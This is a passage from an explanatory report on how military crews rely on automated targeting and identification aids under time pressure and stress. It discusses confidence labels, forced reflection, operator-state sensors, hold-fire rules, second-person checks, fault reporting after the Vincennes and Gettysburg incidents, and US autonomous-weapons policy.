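|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 87% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 74% | 64% |

The extra reliance was reasonable in terms of accuracy. On missions where the aid was highly confident, students were right about 88 percent of the time and would have been right 90 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. The same behaviour could still be a mistake if accepting a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a right one, as it may be with a missile.

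Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on how pilots deal with ice in flight. Pilots who saw an automated aid's current confidence in its advice were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them made it a rule to disagree with the aid when its confidence was low, even though low-confidence advice was sometimes right.

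A rule like that is quick to apply, so hurried crews might depend on it heavily. It works only if the confidence labels are accurate. If jamming makes the software's advice worse but the screen still shows "highly confident", crews will be more likely to follow advice they should be checking.

### Forced reflection

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues studied "cognitive forcing", meaning interface designs that make people think before they accept advice. For example, the software may withhold its recommendation until the person has given an answer. This approach fits the earlier argument that people under pressure stick to their first judgement.

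In Swaroop and colleagues' study, hurried participants took 14 seconds longer per patient when they answered before seeing the AI's advice, and there was only weak evidence that answering first protected them from the effects of hurry. The same delay would take up about a third of the time available to a crew with forty seconds.

Answering first helps only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose, for example, that 10 percent of the software's labels are wrong, and that answering first cuts the share of wrong labels a crew follows from 50 to 40 percent. This prevents one error in every 100 tracks. If the delay makes the crew run out of time on two tracks in 100, and running out of time is as bad as following a wrong label, the crew does better without answering first.

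How much a pause delays a crew's response also depends on when it comes. The crew of the Vincennes tracked Flight 655 for about seven minutes, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide after the first report of a threat. A crew could record its own judgement of a new track while the aircraft is still far away, then see the software's recommendation. Alternatively, the software could prompt a second look only when two sensors disagree. Both designs would cause less delay than a pause before every shot, but they would need testing with crews watching several tracks.

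When staff who choose targets with a program like Maven lack time, the reason is often policy. Commanders who want 1,000 strikes in a day could accept fewer, which would give reviewers time to write down what they see in an image before the software shows its classification. In the Minab case, a reviewer who did this with a recent image might have written "football pitch".

### Sensing the operator's state

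Some researchers hope to build machines that respond to the operator's stress or trust. Sensors would record heart rate, sweating and eye movements while the operator is calm and while he is overloaded, and software would learn to distinguish the two states. During a mission, the software would estimate his state every few seconds. When the estimate passed a set level, the machine might take over a task, remove less urgent tracks from the screen or send his decision to a colleague to check.

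Software that detects when an operator is overloaded can give mostly false alarms even if it seems accurate. Suppose it detects 90 percent of overloaded moments and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If the operator is overloaded in 50 of 1,000 moments, it will correctly flag 45 of them but also flag 95 normal ones, so only 32 percent of its alarms will be right.

No published figure seems to exist for how accurately such software estimates stress or trust in combat. The cortisol results from soldiers and firefighters are of little help, because the hormone peaks too late to guide a decision that takes forty seconds. Heart rate responds much faster, but it also rises with physical effort, such as running up a ladder in body armour.

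Even a perfect estimate of an operator's stress would not determine how the machine should respond. In Cantelon and colleagues' study, soldiers had faster heartbeats on the days with shocks but told friend from enemy just as well. A machine that took over because of their heart rate would have taken decisions away from people who didn't need help. An attack that frightens the operator may also bring jamming or unfamiliar aircraft, which make the software less reliable. The machine would then take on more of the work while being less able to do it well.

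Eye tracking could also be used more simply, to detect skipped checks without estimating trust. On the Vincennes, the captain's adviser did not look at the aircraft's altitude before passing on a report that it was descending. A modern console could detect this and make the altitude flash, whether the officer skipped the check out of fear, hurry or trust in a colleague. But people can look at a number without taking it in, and during a large attack too many readings might flash at once for the warning to help.

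The machine could also monitor the operator's performance, like the software that prompted the aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study to hand over a task. This avoids having to interpret heartbeats, but it requires a task that can be scored continuously, such as keeping a cursor on a target. Identifying aircraft can't be scored this way, because nobody knows until later whether the crew was right.

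### Decisions made before the fight

Commanders can make some judgements while they are calm and build them into procedure, such as where an automatic mode may operate or how certain a crew must be before it fires. Fear is then less likely to change the firing threshold during an attack.

A hold-fire rule is a strict version of this. A commander might forbid a cruiser from firing on aircraft along the route that the carrier's jets use to return, unless a second sensor confirms a missile. If the commander wants the cruiser to fire only on tracks that are at least 20 percent likely to be hostile, a complete ban makes sense as long as fewer than 20 percent of tracks on that route are hostile. An enemy who learned the route could send missiles along it, so the commander would have to change it regularly.

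Early judgements can also be wrong, and people under pressure may never recheck them. The building in Minab had the wrong classification for years before the strike. A procedure that moves decisions to before the fight therefore needs deadlines for checking them again.

Armies also ask a second person to confirm a decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader describes how this check failed in Afghanistan in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting in the mountains for twenty hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

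Ramos uses the case to argue that people should keep the final decision to kill in close combat, although he thinks an AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The case also shows that human confirmation can add less evidence than it seems to. The snipers and gunners agreed, but they were looking at the same mountainside and expected the same enemy.

If two people each miss 20 percent of wrong labels and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent will get past both of them. But if half of each person's misses occur because their shared screen holds no evidence against the label, neither can catch those errors, which make up 10 percent of all wrong labels. The pair will then miss about 11 percent. A second person helps most if he has a different source of information, such as another ship's radar, and has not already heard the first person's opinion.

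### Telling the watch about faults

A report of the faults in the Gettysburg's identification system would have changed what a missing reply meant to the people on watch. Take the earlier example of 50 missiles, which never reply, and 50 friendly jets, of which one is silent if the system works and all are silent if it has failed. If the crew thinks there is a 10 percent chance of failure, the probability that a silent track is friendly is

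(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.11

or 11 percent, compared with about 2 percent if the crew is sure that the system works. Even a vague warning would therefore raise the estimated risk more than fivefold.

Crews can receive such a report before an attack, so it takes little time away from the decision. They also learn from it which part of the system to doubt, whereas general advice to be careful might make them doubt a radar that is working well. Crews can still miss a spoken report when the watch changes or the voice circuits are busy. A lasting mark beside every affected track might be safer, although a crew could learn to ignore it if the system is faulty most of the time.

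Since the shootdown, the US Navy has begun 15 training initiatives and put more than $55 million into corrections to Aegis. It does not seem to have published an evaluation of either, so there is no public evidence that these changes have helped crews better calibrate their reliance on the system.

A period without shootdowns would be weak evidence of improvement. If a US ship shot down a friendly aircraft once every five years on average, there would be a 67 percent chance of none in the next two years even if nothing had improved. The Navy could learn more by secretly switching off the identification system during exercises, then recording how long each watch takes to notice and how many watches fire on a friendly track. It would also need to test some crews that had received only the training or only the new equipment, to separate the effects of the two.

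### What US policy requires

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, sets requirements for training, interfaces and testing in addition to the "appropriate levels of human judgment" described earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators and commanders must have training and procedures that help them understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and the department must test hardware and software in realistic environments against enemies who adapt.

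These requirements cover several of the weaknesses in past cases, but a crew could still follow the mistakes of a system that met them. In the 2024 experiment, for instance, the fuller display was easier to use than the basic one, but students accepted just as much wrong advice. The requirements also call for tests of hardware and software but don't explicitly call for tests with tired or frightened operators, though a demanding tester could include them under "realistic".

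The 2023 text may not remain in force for long. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. No new text seems to have been announced publicly, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. However, it could have been changed without a public announcement. The law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of a change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but that notice need not be public.

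The update could also change which systems the directive covers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should expand to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Currently, a program like Maven can shape thousands of strikes without clearly falling under the directive's rules on training and interfaces.

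Targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon says a person is always involved in critical operational decisions. If systems that initiate actions come into use, staff who now approve recommendations would instead have to notice and stop bad ones. In Rebensky and colleagues' drone experiment, participants, who were not under attack, corrected the fewest wrong labels when they had only a veto.
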